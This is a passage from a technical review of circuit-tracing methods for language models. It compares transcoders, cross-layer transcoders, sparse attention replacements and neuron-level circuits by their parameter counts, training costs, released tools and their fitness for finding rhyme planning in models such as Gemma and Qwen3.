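Another example shows how a graph without this information can mislead. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, much of the input comes from fairly similar features at "banana", which don't explain the different answers. The answers differ because one set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another set does so when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the heads' queries was enough to change the answer to "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

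The method still leaves parts of the explanation open. An attention head divides its attention among all earlier positions, so a high score at one position matters only relative to the others, and researchers have to search by hand for the feature pairs that kept those other scores low. Error nodes also hide parts of the computation. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues traced its choice to "correct answer" features at "1945", but they could not tell how the model had computed those features because error nodes obscured the inputs from other words.

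The examples of this method cover repeated names, opposites, multiple choice and checking facts. In a couplet, the method could show which features at "starving" make an attention head attend to the line break, and whether the "rabbit" features at the line break contribute to that attention.

### Sparse replacements for attention

Another approach is to replace the attention layers with simpler parts. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which does for attention roughly what a transcoder does for an MLP. Lorsa has far more heads than the original attention layer, but only a few are active at each token. Each head writes along a single direction, so researchers can label it the way they label a feature.

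Many of these heads may do nothing after training. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) notes that a substantial fraction of Lorsa's parameters are dead in this sense. It attributes this partly to random starting values, because the outputs of real attention layers occupy only a small part of the available space. Starting the heads inside that part sharply reduced the number of dead parameters and improved the reconstruction.

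The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has combined Lorsa with MLP transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. The resulting graphs show attention units as separate nodes alongside the MLP features. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes how to generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on the Neuronpedia website.

This makes it easier to see which part of attention carried a given piece of information. A Lorsa head still attends by matching a query with a key, much as an ordinary head does, so why they match must be explained separately. Qwen3-1.7B is also a poor model for studying planning, since Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of it there.

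### Features that stay inactive

Attribution graphs normally show only active features. Inactive features contribute nothing to the output, but their inactivity may be what explains it. In Haiku, features that represent being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, the graph leaves out the suppressed features, so it doesn't show that their suppression is part of why Haiku answered.

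A plan can also depend on ruling words out. Haiku's graph shows "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, but it can't show whether the model suppressed other rhymes before they became active. If a researcher already suspects that a particular word was suppressed, she can add its inactive feature to the graph and see what suppressed it. Otherwise, she would have to search tens of millions of inactive features.

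Some inhibition is visible but hard to interpret. In the carrot couplet, one late-layer feature that typically activates just before "rabbit" lowers the score of "rabbit" and raises the scores of the fragments "ra" and "bit". Lindsey and colleagues often see such features in late layers and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure of their exact role.

For the questions about names, Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing Michael Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin, and examining every feature that was active in at least one of the two prompts. A researcher could do the same with two first lines that have the same rhyme but suit different endings. This would reveal a rejected word only if the other line activated it. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's joint report still lists finding important suppressive edges as an open problem.

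## The cost of transcoders and the open models that have them

Someone has to train transcoders for all of a model's MLP layers before anyone can trace its circuits. The transcoders together usually have several times as many parameters as the model. This is one reason most open circuit studies use small models, in which researchers have found the least planning.

### How many parameters transcoders need

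Suppose a model has L layers and a residual stream of width d, and each layer gets N features. In a set of per-layer transcoders, every feature has one encoder vector and one decoder vector, each with d numbers. Leaving out the small bias terms, the set has

$$P_{PLT} = 2LNd$$

parameters. A CLT has half of these, the LNd encoder parameters, but a feature in layer ℓ needs a decoder vector for that layer and for each later one, which makes L − ℓ + 1 vectors. The decoders therefore have

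$$Nd \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (L-\ell+1) = \frac{NdL(L+1)}{2}$$

parameters. With the encoders included, a CLT is (L + 3)/4 times as large as a per-layer set with the same number of features.

Hanna and Piotrowski, in *Circuit Tracer Transcoders*, released a CLT for Gemma 2 2B with 98,304 features in each of the model's 26 layers. Each layer's features have a separate decoder for that layer and for every later one, which makes 351 decoders. Gemma's width is 2,304, so the decoders have 98,304 × 2,304 × 351, or about 80 billion, parameters. The encoders add 6 billion. Gemma 2 2B has about 2.6 billion.

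Hanna and Ameisen avoided the squared term by using per-layer transcoders. Qwen3 14B has 40 layers and a width of 5,120, so its transcoders with 163,840 features per layer have 2 × 40 × 163,840 × 5,120 parameters in total, or about 67 billion.

The table compares a CLT with a set of per-layer transcoders for each of three models. Researchers have released the CLT for Gemma 2 and the per-layer sets for the other two. The remaining figures come only from the formulas.

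| Model | Layers | Width | Features per layer | Per-layer set | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2,304 | 98,304 | 12 billion | 85 billion |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 5,120 | 163,840 | 67 billion | 721 billion |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 262,144 | 175 billion | 2.8 trillion |

The layers of a transformer have very roughly 12Ld² parameters, where L is the number of layers and d is the dimension of the residual stream. Qwen3 14B's transcoders have 32 features per layer for each dimension of the residual stream, so they have 64Ld² parameters, about five times as many. This ratio stays the same for larger models as long as the number of features per layer grows in proportion to d. For a CLT, the ratio also rises with the number of layers.

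The transcoders for all five Qwen3 models have N = 163,840 features per layer, which is 160 per dimension in the 0.6B model but only 32 in the 14B model. The larger models' transcoders are therefore more likely to miss features, so the difference in features per dimension can't explain why Hanna and Ameisen found more planning features in larger models.

### Training costs

The Anthropic researchers who introduced CLTs estimated the compute needed to train them for two open models. For Gemma 2 2B, a CLT with two million features in total, trained on a billion tokens, would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU with 80GB of memory. For Gemma 2 9B, a CLT with five million features, trained on three billion tokens, would take 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, or 3,844 H100-hours.

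These figures come from the parameter counts, since training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The smaller CLT would have about 67 billion parameters and train on 1 billion tokens, which takes 6 × 67 billion × 1 billion = 4.0 × 10²⁰ operations. The CLT for the 9B model takes 18 times as much compute because it has 2.5 times the features, three times the training tokens, about 1.6 times the width and about 1.6 times as many vectors per feature.

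By the same rule, training the hypothetical CLT for Qwen3 14B on three billion tokens would take about 7,200 H100-hours, or more than five weeks on a machine with eight H100s. A well-funded laboratory could afford that, but memory is the harder limit. According to Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's August 2025 report on circuit research, the parameters can be 16-bit numbers, but the two running averages kept by Adam, the usual training algorithm, have to be 32-bit. That is ten bytes per parameter, before counting gradients and activations. The Gemma 2 2B CLT would need about 850GB, or eleven H100s, and the one for Qwen3 14B would need about 90 H100s.

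Contributors to the joint report had some success with a version of Adam that drops one of its two averages, and in some cases with storing the averages in 8 bits. They also found that CLTs gave better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, and in GPT-2 this held even with equal numbers of parameters. But the difference was not dramatic, so per-layer transcoders are a reasonable choice for models where a CLT would be too large to train.

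### Making CLTs cheaper to train

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present an open library for training CLTs and building graphs from them. They used it to train a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B on 300 million tokens, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s. They describe the library as the first open implementation to train CLTs on a model of this size, although the joint report had already included results for CLTs on the same model.

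Much of the cost comes from the training data, the inputs and outputs of every MLP layer on hundreds of millions of tokens. According to Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, storing these for a billion tokens of Llama 3.2 1B takes more than 130TB. CLT-Forge rounds the values to 8 bits and compresses them, which Draye and colleagues say reduced the storage for their run from about 20TB to about 4TB. Rounding adds an error of 12.5%, which isn't negligible given that the finished CLTs leave 20% to 30% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained.

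EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, avoids storing the data at all. Its clt-training library runs the language model alongside the CLT and uses each activation as soon as it is available, so it can't shuffle the tokens first. Anthropic's researchers found that CLTs trained without shuffling were significantly worse, but according to the joint report, the lack of shuffling makes training less stable and has little effect on the final result.

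A CLT may also be too large to fit on one GPU. In ordinary parallel training, every GPU holds a complete copy and processes different data. The Llama CLT has about 20 billion parameters, so each copy would need about 200GB. CLT-Forge instead gives each GPU a share of the features. Each GPU computes what its features contribute to the MLP outputs, and the library adds up the contributions. EleutherAI's library divides the decoders by output dimension, so the GPUs need to exchange only the few active features. In a test on four GPUs, this method used 48% of the available computing power, compared with 40% for dividing the features.

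Most of the arithmetic is also unnecessary, because inactive features contribute nothing to the output. A third of the way through the Llama run, the number of active features had fallen below 100. CLT-Forge monitors this number and, once it is low enough, looks up only the decoder vectors of active features instead of multiplying by the whole decoder matrix. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) used a similar technique, which made the computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square, although the number of parameters still grows with the square.

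McDougall and colleagues also saved time by building their CLTs from trained single-layer models. They took features from each layer in order, from first to last. Whenever they took a feature, they excluded the most similar features in later layers so that the CLT would not start with many copies of the same concept. Then they trained the CLT while gradually lowering the target number of active features.

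Even with these savings, training takes longer than the estimates suggest. The six-operations rule gives about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ operations for the Llama run, which eight H100s working at half their peak speed would finish in two and a half hours. The run took 17 hours, even with sparse decoding, and moving data probably accounts for much of the difference. It also used relatively few tokens. Anthropic trained its largest CLT for Haiku on about 16 billion, more than 50 times as many.

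### Linear shortcuts

Skip transcoders are a cheaper way to improve the imitation. They add a linear map from the MLP's input to its output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec} + W_{skip}\,x .$$

The linear map reproduces the linear part of the MLP's computation, so the features only have to account for the rest. It adds only d² parameters per layer, about 1.8 billion in total for Gemma 3 27B.

The evidence on whether skip transcoders make better circuits is mixed. In the joint report's GPT-2 experiments, they reconstructed the MLP outputs better but generally had worse replacement scores than ordinary per-layer transcoders at the same sparsity. The contributors suspect that the shortcut passes on errors from earlier layers. McDougall and colleagues found that graphs from skip transcoders needed fewer nodes to account for a given share of the influence, though they tested only one prompt in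 Gemma 3 1B. Both results could be right, because the second comparison measured how compact the graph was, not how much of the output traced back to the prompt.

Some older graphs make the problem look worse than it is. Decode Research's *Releases*, the change log of the circuit-tracer library, reports a bug that left the shortcut out when calculating the error nodes of skip transcoders, which made them too large. The bug affected graphs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 until it was fixed in January 2026.

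### Tracing costs

Tracing takes much less compute than training. Hanna and Ameisen say their Qwen3 experiments can run on a GPU with 40GB of memory, and take about a day on an H200, which has about 140GB. They recommend 3TB of disk space for the models, transcoders and circuits.

Qwen3 14B's transcoders alone take up 134GB in 16-bit numbers. They can still work with a 40GB GPU because circuit-tracer leaves most of them on disk. It loads a feature's decoder vector, about 10KB, only when the feature is active. It needs all the encoders, because it has to compute every feature's activation to know which features are active, but it can load them as it needs them, and one layer's encoder is only 1.7GB. The model and all the encoders together take up about 97GB, which fits on an H200 but not on an 80GB GPU. This probably helps explain why the H200 was so much faster.

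The graph can also become too large. The number of active features grows with the length of the prompt, and the number of possible edges grows with its square. If a prompt activated 400,000 features, a table of all the edges between them would take 640GB at four bytes per edge. Hanna and Ameisen's limit of 7,500 features would reduce this to 225MB, but the graph would leave out more than 98% of the active features. Longer prompts would lose an even larger share.

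### Tools and released transcoders

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the circuit-tracer library in May, with support for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Hanna and Piotrowski developed it in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and Decode Research, which runs the website Neuronpedia, now maintains it. The library finds circuits, displays them and runs interventions, but it doesn't train transcoders. EleutherAI independently released Attribute, a library that also builds attribution graphs and works with CLTs.

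Researchers can use Neuronpedia to build graphs without writing code. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the site by August 2025. Hanna and colleagues list Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B as the models available there in November 2025. They also say that a free cloud GPU is enough to run circuit-tracer on Gemma 2 2B.

The table shows the main open transcoder sets that cover every MLP layer of a model. Hanna and colleagues list most of them in the description of circuit-tracer 0.5.0 (April 2026). The account name mntss appears on many of the files, including the CLTs that Hanna and colleagues trained. Neuronpedia credits Zhao and colleagues at Meta with the transcoders for Llama 3 8B. The set for images comes from *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026).

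| Model | Sizes | Transcoder type | Released by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | Per-layer and CLT | Hanna and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | Per-layer | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | CLT, in two sizes | Hanna and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | Per-layer | Hanna and colleagues |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 8B | Per-layer | Zhao and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Per-layer | Google DeepMind |
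| Gemma 3 | 270M, 1B | CLT | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma 3, text and images | 4B | Per-layer | Yang and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | CLT | mntss |

The Gemma 3 sets belong to Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025. For each model size, McDougall and colleagues provide transcoders for the base and instruction-tuned models, with about 16,000 or 262,000 features per layer. They trained CLTs only for the two smallest models because CLTs for larger models have too many parameters. By the parameter formula, a CLT for the 27B model with 262,144 features per layer would have about a hundred times as many parameters as the model itself.

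Released weights are not always ready to use. When circuit-tracer added support for Gemma Scope 2 in January 2026, it could display graphs only for the 270M models and some 1B models. The others lacked the files of example texts that people need to name the features. Decode Research said the missing files would follow within days. Gemma 3 also requires a different software back end, which is experimental, slower and less memory-efficient, according to the April description.

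### What other groups reproduced

By August 2025, several groups had built their own implementations of attribution graphs. According to the joint report, they reproduced many of the original findings, and the graphs generally made sense, though some parts were uninterpretable and others were missing. The report adds that the behaviours were often less exciting than Haiku's because the models were small.

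Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment in Gemma 2 2B. The model gave "Austin" a probability of 44%, and the graph contained Texas features between "Dallas" and the answer. When the researchers multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set California features from a prompt about Oakland to ten times their original values, "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%. So this small model also uses the state as an intermediate step.

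In a second test, they gave the same model the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"). The graph had separate features for basketball and for Spanish. The model normally continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their original values, it wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics", switching to English but staying on the subject of basketball, as expected from the graph.

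These tests are good evidence that the method works outside Claude, but they are not fully independent, because two of circuit-tracer's four authors also worked on the original study. Goodfire, an interpretability company, provided a more independent check. Its *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes CLTs trained on GPT-2 small and tested on the "greater-than" task, in which the model must complete a range of years with a later year. Researchers had already worked out the circuit for this task by other means, so Goodfire could compare its graphs with the known circuit.

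None of this reproduces Haiku's rhyme planning, which Jacopin failed to find in two of the same small models.

### Circuits for images

Yang and colleagues extended the method to how Gemma 3 4B processes images. The model converts each image into 256 tokens and processes them along with the text. They trained transcoders on both images and text, which took about 60 hours on eight H100s. These transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs better than transcoders trained on text alone, when each type was tested on the kind of data it was trained on.

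Tracing a simple question about a picture takes 20 minutes on an H100, compared with a minute or two for a text prompt in Qwen3 14B. Interpreting the roughly 1,000 features in one graph required collecting the images and texts that most activate them, which took 20 H100-hours, 60 times as long as computing the graph. People then had to group the features by hand.

In one experiment, the model completed "This is the planet" for pictures of Mars and Earth. Yang and colleagues suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth, and the later features and the output changed to match Earth. The picture of Mars also activated features for space shuttles, although there was none in the picture or the prompt. For an image of a simple sum such as 1 + 2, visual features for the digit 3 appeared in the middle layers.

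They also examined why the model miscounts the fingers on a six-fingered hand. Features for hands strongly activated features for "five", while the visual features for "6" were no more active than those for unrelated numbers. The model seems to have features that can count objects in an image, but its general knowledge about hands overrides them.

The causal evidence is weaker than in the text studies, because Yang and colleagues replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders before intervening, and judged the results by inspection. They also say it is hard to distinguish features that carry out a visual calculation from features that represent its result. The is/are task in Qwen3 has a similar ambiguity.

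### Models above eight billion parameters

In April 2026, Hanna and Ameisen wrote that open circuit work on models above 8B was still rare, and large-scale work on feature circuits rarer still, because large models lacked open transcoders. The point about transcoders was already becoming outdated. Gemma Scope 2 had covered the 12B and 27B models since December, and the April description of circuit-tracer lists a CLT for GPT-OSS 20B.

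Hanna and Ameisen's study of Qwen3 14B remains the main example of planning research with transcoder circuits above 8B. Several newer projects on larger models trace individual neurons instead, including *ADAG* (2026), which does so in Qwen3 32B. Transcoders for the newest models may cover very little of them. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) trained transcoders for Qwen3.5 27B, but only to replace one weight matrix in one layer, so they can't trace a path through the model. Neuronpedia hosts sparse autoencoders for larger models, including Olmo 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, but these don't approximate the MLPs' computation, so they can't replace transcoders in an attribution graph.

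Mixture-of-experts models are harder to compare by size. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, in place of one large one, and a router selects a few of them for each token. GPT-OSS 20B uses only about 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters for each token. The size of a set of transcoders depends on the model's depth and width and on the number of features, not on the number of experts. A set for a mixture-of-experts model could therefore be fairly small relative to the model's total size, although it may need more features to imitate so many experts. The April list has no scores for how well the GPT-OSS CLT imitates them.

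In a preliminary study of two such models from the Qwen family, Shabalin and Piotrowski built graphs from neurons for 23 short prompts and added up the influence of each expert's neurons. One model selects 10 of 512 experts per token, and the other selects 8 of 256. On a scale from 0, where all experts have equal influence, to 1, where a single expert has all of it, the average layer scored 0.92. Dividing the influence equally among the active experts would have given 0.62. So a few experts have most of the influence on a given prompt, which could make circuits in these models easier to search. They caution that some of their observations come from inspecting only a handful of graphs.

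Gemma 3 27B is currently the most promising model for tracing rhyme planning. It is one of only two open models in which changing the line break strongly changes the rhyme, and the other, Gemma 2 9B, is not in the table of open transcoder sets. The patching and steering experiments that found this effect don't show which features form the plan or what those features affect. The model takes up about 54GB and its smaller transcoders, with 16,384 features per layer, add about 22GB, so someone with a single H200 could trace a couplet and check whether the line break holds only the sound of the rhyme or, as in Haiku, particular words.

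## Tracing circuits without transcoders

Before transcoders, researchers built circuits from whole attention heads and MLP layers, and used activation patching to find the important ones. They mostly studied small models such as GPT-2 small. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) applied this approach to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The paper studied multiple-choice questions, on which Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time and a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family did no better than guessing. Of Chinchilla's 5,200 heads and MLP layers, 45 accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the right letter. Some of these heads attend to the letter of the correct answer and copy it. They seem to find it by its place in the list, but this explanation held only partly when the researchers replaced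 A, B, C and D with random letters. The researchers could find the important components even in a model this large, but had more difficulty working out what information those components used.

### Neurons as nodes

The simplest replacement for transcoder features is the model's own neurons, which most researchers had rejected as too polysemantic and too numerous. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons had used the wrong units. An MLP layer computes thousands of neuron activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce the vector it adds to the residual stream. Earlier work had treated each number in that output vector as a neuron, although each one mixes contributions from all the neurons. Using the activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller.

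Arora and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones, and set the others to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the preference. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features needed about as many nodes, and could also include error nodes, which neuron circuits don't need. Results for Gemma 2 2B and 9B were similar.

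A circuit also needs edges. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to recover just over 80% of the preference. That is too many for a person to look through, although 200 neurons would be manageable.

### Estimating effects with RelP

The ranking depends on a method called relevance patching, or RelP, which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduced as a more accurate form of attribution patching. Attribution patching estimates what would happen if one replaced a component's activation n with its value from another prompt:

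$$\hat{c}(n) = (n_{patch} - n_{original})^{T}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial n},$$

where L is the output of interest, such as the difference between the scores for "have" and "has". This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together, whereas activation patching takes a separate run for each. But gradients describe only tiny changes, and they become unreliable in deep networks.

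RelP keeps the formula but changes how the backward pass treats the nonlinear parts of the model. It freezes attention patterns and normalisation denominators, as attribution graphs do. It also has to deal with the neurons, which attribution graphs avoid by using transcoders. In Llama and Qwen3, a neuron's activation is

$$h = \sigma(g)\, g\, u,$$

where g and u are two weighted sums of the layer's input and σ is a smooth function between 0 and 1. RelP treats σ(g) as a constant s. If one then multiplies each input by its gradient and adds up the results, the total is

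$$g\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial g} + u\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial u} = s\,g\,u + s\,g\,u = 2h .$$

This counts the activation twice, so RelP halves the gradient. The contributions then add up to h, much as the edges into a transcoder feature add up to its pre-activation. To compute an edge between two neurons, Arora and colleagues multiply the first neuron's activation by the gradient of the second neuron with respect to that activation. They block gradients through the MLP layers in between, so the edge measures a direct effect.

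RelP can be much more accurate than attribution patching. On 100 prompts in GPT-2 Large, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods' estimates for MLP outputs with the results of actual activation patching. The correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. They tested models of up to seven billion parameters and found smaller gains for attention outputs.

The contributions add up by construction, so the fact that they do doesn't show that an edge predicts the effect of changing the first neuron. Actually changing that neuron would also alter σ(g), which RelP holds fixed. Transcoder graphs have a similar weakness, because they hold the error terms fixed.

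### Why earlier comparisons favoured features

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found neurons much less efficient than features. In the small model Pythia-70M, about 100 sparse autoencoder features accounted for most of the performance on subject–verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. The choice of units might explain the disagreement with Arora and colleagues, because Rezaei Jafari's team followed the set-up of Marks and colleagues, which Arora's team says used MLP outputs. The attribution rule can't explain it, since both teams used RelP. The models also differ, and Arora and colleagues suggest that the newer kind of MLP, which multiplies two sums together, may let a model store more concepts without losing sparsity.

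Anthropic's researchers had also found that neurons did worse than transcoder features in their attribution graphs. But they selected neurons whose activations exceeded a threshold, and a neuron can be very active without affecting the next word. Arora and colleagues instead selected neurons by their estimated effect on the output. They also point out that Anthropic did not report the most direct comparison, which would replace the features with neurons and keep the rest of the tracing method the same.

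The two results also concern different questions, and neither experiment tested planning. A few hundred neurons can control the choice between "have" and "has" even if neurons are a poor way to describe everything a model computes on a prompt.

### What neuron circuits reveal

Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a substantial effect and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups much like those in Haiku's circuit, including neurons for Texas, for saying a capital and for saying "Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Suppressing any of the groups changed the top answer, except the group for the general idea of a state.

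They also varied a single "say a capital" neuron between zero and twice its normal activation on 50 such questions. This switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. This range is milder than the negative multiples that transcoder studies often need, so the result is better evidence of what the neuron normally does.

However, this account leaves out most of the 257 neurons, and some of those it includes are hard to name. One of the "Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un". In the agreement task, an important neuron activated positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. A researcher who finds such a neuron active before a rhyme can't be sure which of its meanings the model is using.

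*ADAG* tries to make these circuits readable by grouping neurons automatically. It records which words of the prompt activated each neuron and which possible next tokens the neuron promotes or suppresses. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, then uses language models to write and score a description of each group. The usual method, which looks at the text around a neuron's strongest activations, can miss influences from farther away. For example, the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token more than half the time.

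The automatic groups passed some causal tests. In Llama, zeroing a group labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas", with a probability of 93%. The team repeated the experiment in Qwen3 32B, which is larger than any model in the open transcoder sets. Zeroing the group for Austin and Dallas reduced the probability of "Austin" to 2.6%, while zeroing any of the other groups, with one exception, left it above 99%.

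Addition was harder to disrupt: for 18 + 24, zeroing or doubling any single group of neurons left 42 as the top answer. The groups looked relevant, and one was active mainly for sums near 40 or 140, but the model seems to have enough parallel routes to compensate. If a model also stores a plan through parallel routes, suppressing one group of neurons might not remove the planned word.

This kind of tracing is fast. On four H100s, the team traced 10,000 addition prompts in Llama in about six hours, or roughly two seconds per prompt.

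### Explaining where heads attend

Neuron circuits still freeze the attention patterns. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) starts from attention instead. Its method, ACC++, builds a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers at particular tokens, and whose edges are signals, the information that causes a head to attend to one token rather than another.

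Kamath and colleagues explained attention scores with trained features, whereas Franco and colleagues use directions that come from the head's own query–key matrix. A standard operation, singular value decomposition, splits the matrix into pairs of directions u_k and v_k with strengths σ_k, so the score is

$$x_d^{T}\, \Omega\, x_s = \sum_{k} (x_d \cdot u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot x_s),$$

where x_d is the vector at the attending token, x_s is the vector at the other token, and Ω is the head's matrix. Since x_d is the sum of the outputs o_i of earlier components, each component and direction makes a separate contribution:

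$$(o_i \cdot u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot x_s).$$

ACC++ ranks these contributions by their estimated effect on the head's final attention weight, accounting for the fact that attention is divided among all earlier tokens. It then removes them, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold, typically 1.5 to 2.5 times what the token would get under uniform attention. The removed contributions become edges. The method does the same for the token that receives the attention, then repeats the procedure for the heads that sent the signals. It needs only one forward pass and no second prompt.

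The resulting graphs are small. One task uses sentences like "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", which should continue with "Kelly". In Gemma 2 2B, the graphs for this task averaged 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 and 7,086 for the method's predecessor.

They also showed differences that averaging over prompts would hide. When the recipient's name comes second, as it does here, GPT-2 small marks "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and a later head uses this mark to find the name. When the recipient comes first, the same head receives very different signals, with less specific information about the sentence's structure. A model could likewise use the same heads to retrieve rhymes in two poems but rely on different cues in each.

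Describing the signals is harder in the larger models. A language model proposed a description of each signal, and a judge model tested whether the description fit texts with a strong signal better than random texts. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The test is lenient, because a description passes if it does detectably better than chance.

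A bigger limitation for studying planning is that ACC++ can identify a signal from an MLP but not what caused it. In the trace for the Dallas question in Gemma 2 2B, an MLP causes a head to attend to geographic associations at "Dallas", and the head moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt. Franco and colleagues describe no separate step for Texas, although Hanna and colleagues had found Texas features that affect the answer in the same model. That step may take place inside MLPs, which ACC++ can't trace through. The edges also show why a head attends to a token but not what it copies from that token, so a planned word could pass through a head without appearing on any edge.

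### Learning circuits from correlations

Another way to avoid tracing each prompt is to record a model's activity on many inputs and look for statistical dependencies. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, do this with a method called CircuitLasso. If the columns of Z_i and Z_j hold the activations at an earlier and a later layer for each input, the method finds the matrix A that minimises

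$$\lVert Z_j - A^{T} Z_i \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the error in predicting the later activations from the earlier ones, and the second pushes most entries of A to zero. The nonzero entries are the edges. Their direction is known in advance because later layers can't affect earlier ones. The method needs no interventions or backward passes.

Yin and colleagues compared CircuitLasso with two versions of edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of edges from gradients. They used 17 small transformers, most of them built to contain a known circuit. CircuitLasso's graphs differed from the correct ones by 3.16 edges on average, compared with 2.98 for the more accurate gradient method, but it took 16 seconds per circuit instead of 49. About four fifths of its errors were missing edges.

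It still relies on some auxiliary networks, because its interpretable circuits use features from existing sparse autoencoders. The number of possible edges also grows with the square of the number of features. Two layers with 163,840 features each, as in Qwen3's transcoders, would have about 27 billion possible edges between them.

The more serious problem is that one feature can predict another without causing it. In GPT-2 small, the method plausibly connected a feature for hunger and thirst to a later one for "ate" and "eat", but it also connected a hunger feature to one for words such as "himself". Yin and colleagues call the second connection spurious and attribute it to words that often occur together in the data. Ablation tests supported the circuit as a whole but did not validate each edge.

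They also used the method on Gemma 2 9B to find features that made a classifier rely on gender when predicting people's professions. Finding them took 107 seconds, compared with 908 seconds for an intervention-based method. This task used features from a single layer, so it doesn't show that the method can recover a circuit running through a model of that size.

### Models trained to be sparse

One can train a model to have few connections from the start, instead of searching an ordinary model for a small circuit. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They then removed everything a given task didn't need. In one of the resulting circuits, the model closes a string in a Python program with the same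 kind of quotation mark that opened it. One unit detects a quotation mark and another records its kind. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the kind recorded by the second.

Here the edges are the model's actual weights, so there is no imitation of the model that could be unfaithful. At a given size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Researchers have found planning in far larger models, so a sparse model of this kind may not plan at all. The team also reported preliminary work on using sparse models to explain existing ones.

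### Which methods could show a plan

To show planning, a method has to find a representation of the later word and connect it to the words written before it.

| Approach | Nodes | What an edge means | Largest model traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron circuits | MLP neurons at one token | One neuron directly contributes to another | Qwen3 32B |
| ACC++ | Heads and MLP layers at one token | A signal makes a head attend to a token | Gemma 2 2B |
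| CircuitLasso | Neurons or autoencoder features | One unit helps predict another across many inputs | GPT-2 small, for a full feature circuit |
| Weight-sparse models | Units of a specially trained model | A nonzero weight connects two units | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |

Neuron circuits are the best candidate for tracing planning without transcoders. They describe a single prompt, keep track of token positions, and can start from any word the model writes. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 32B the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" but didn't trace its answer. A neuron circuit for "an" could show whether neurons for "accountant" are already active at "is" and feed into neurons that promote "an". Zeroing the "accountant" neurons, and comparing the effect with zeroing the same number of random neurons, would test the connection.

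The same approach could check transcoder circuits in Gemma 3 27B, the largest open model known to use a rhyme stored at the line break. If neurons and transcoder features both represented particular words there, the result would be unlikely to be an artifact of transcoder training. ACC++ could also identify the cues that make later heads attend to the line break, if it works on a model ten times larger than any it has traced.

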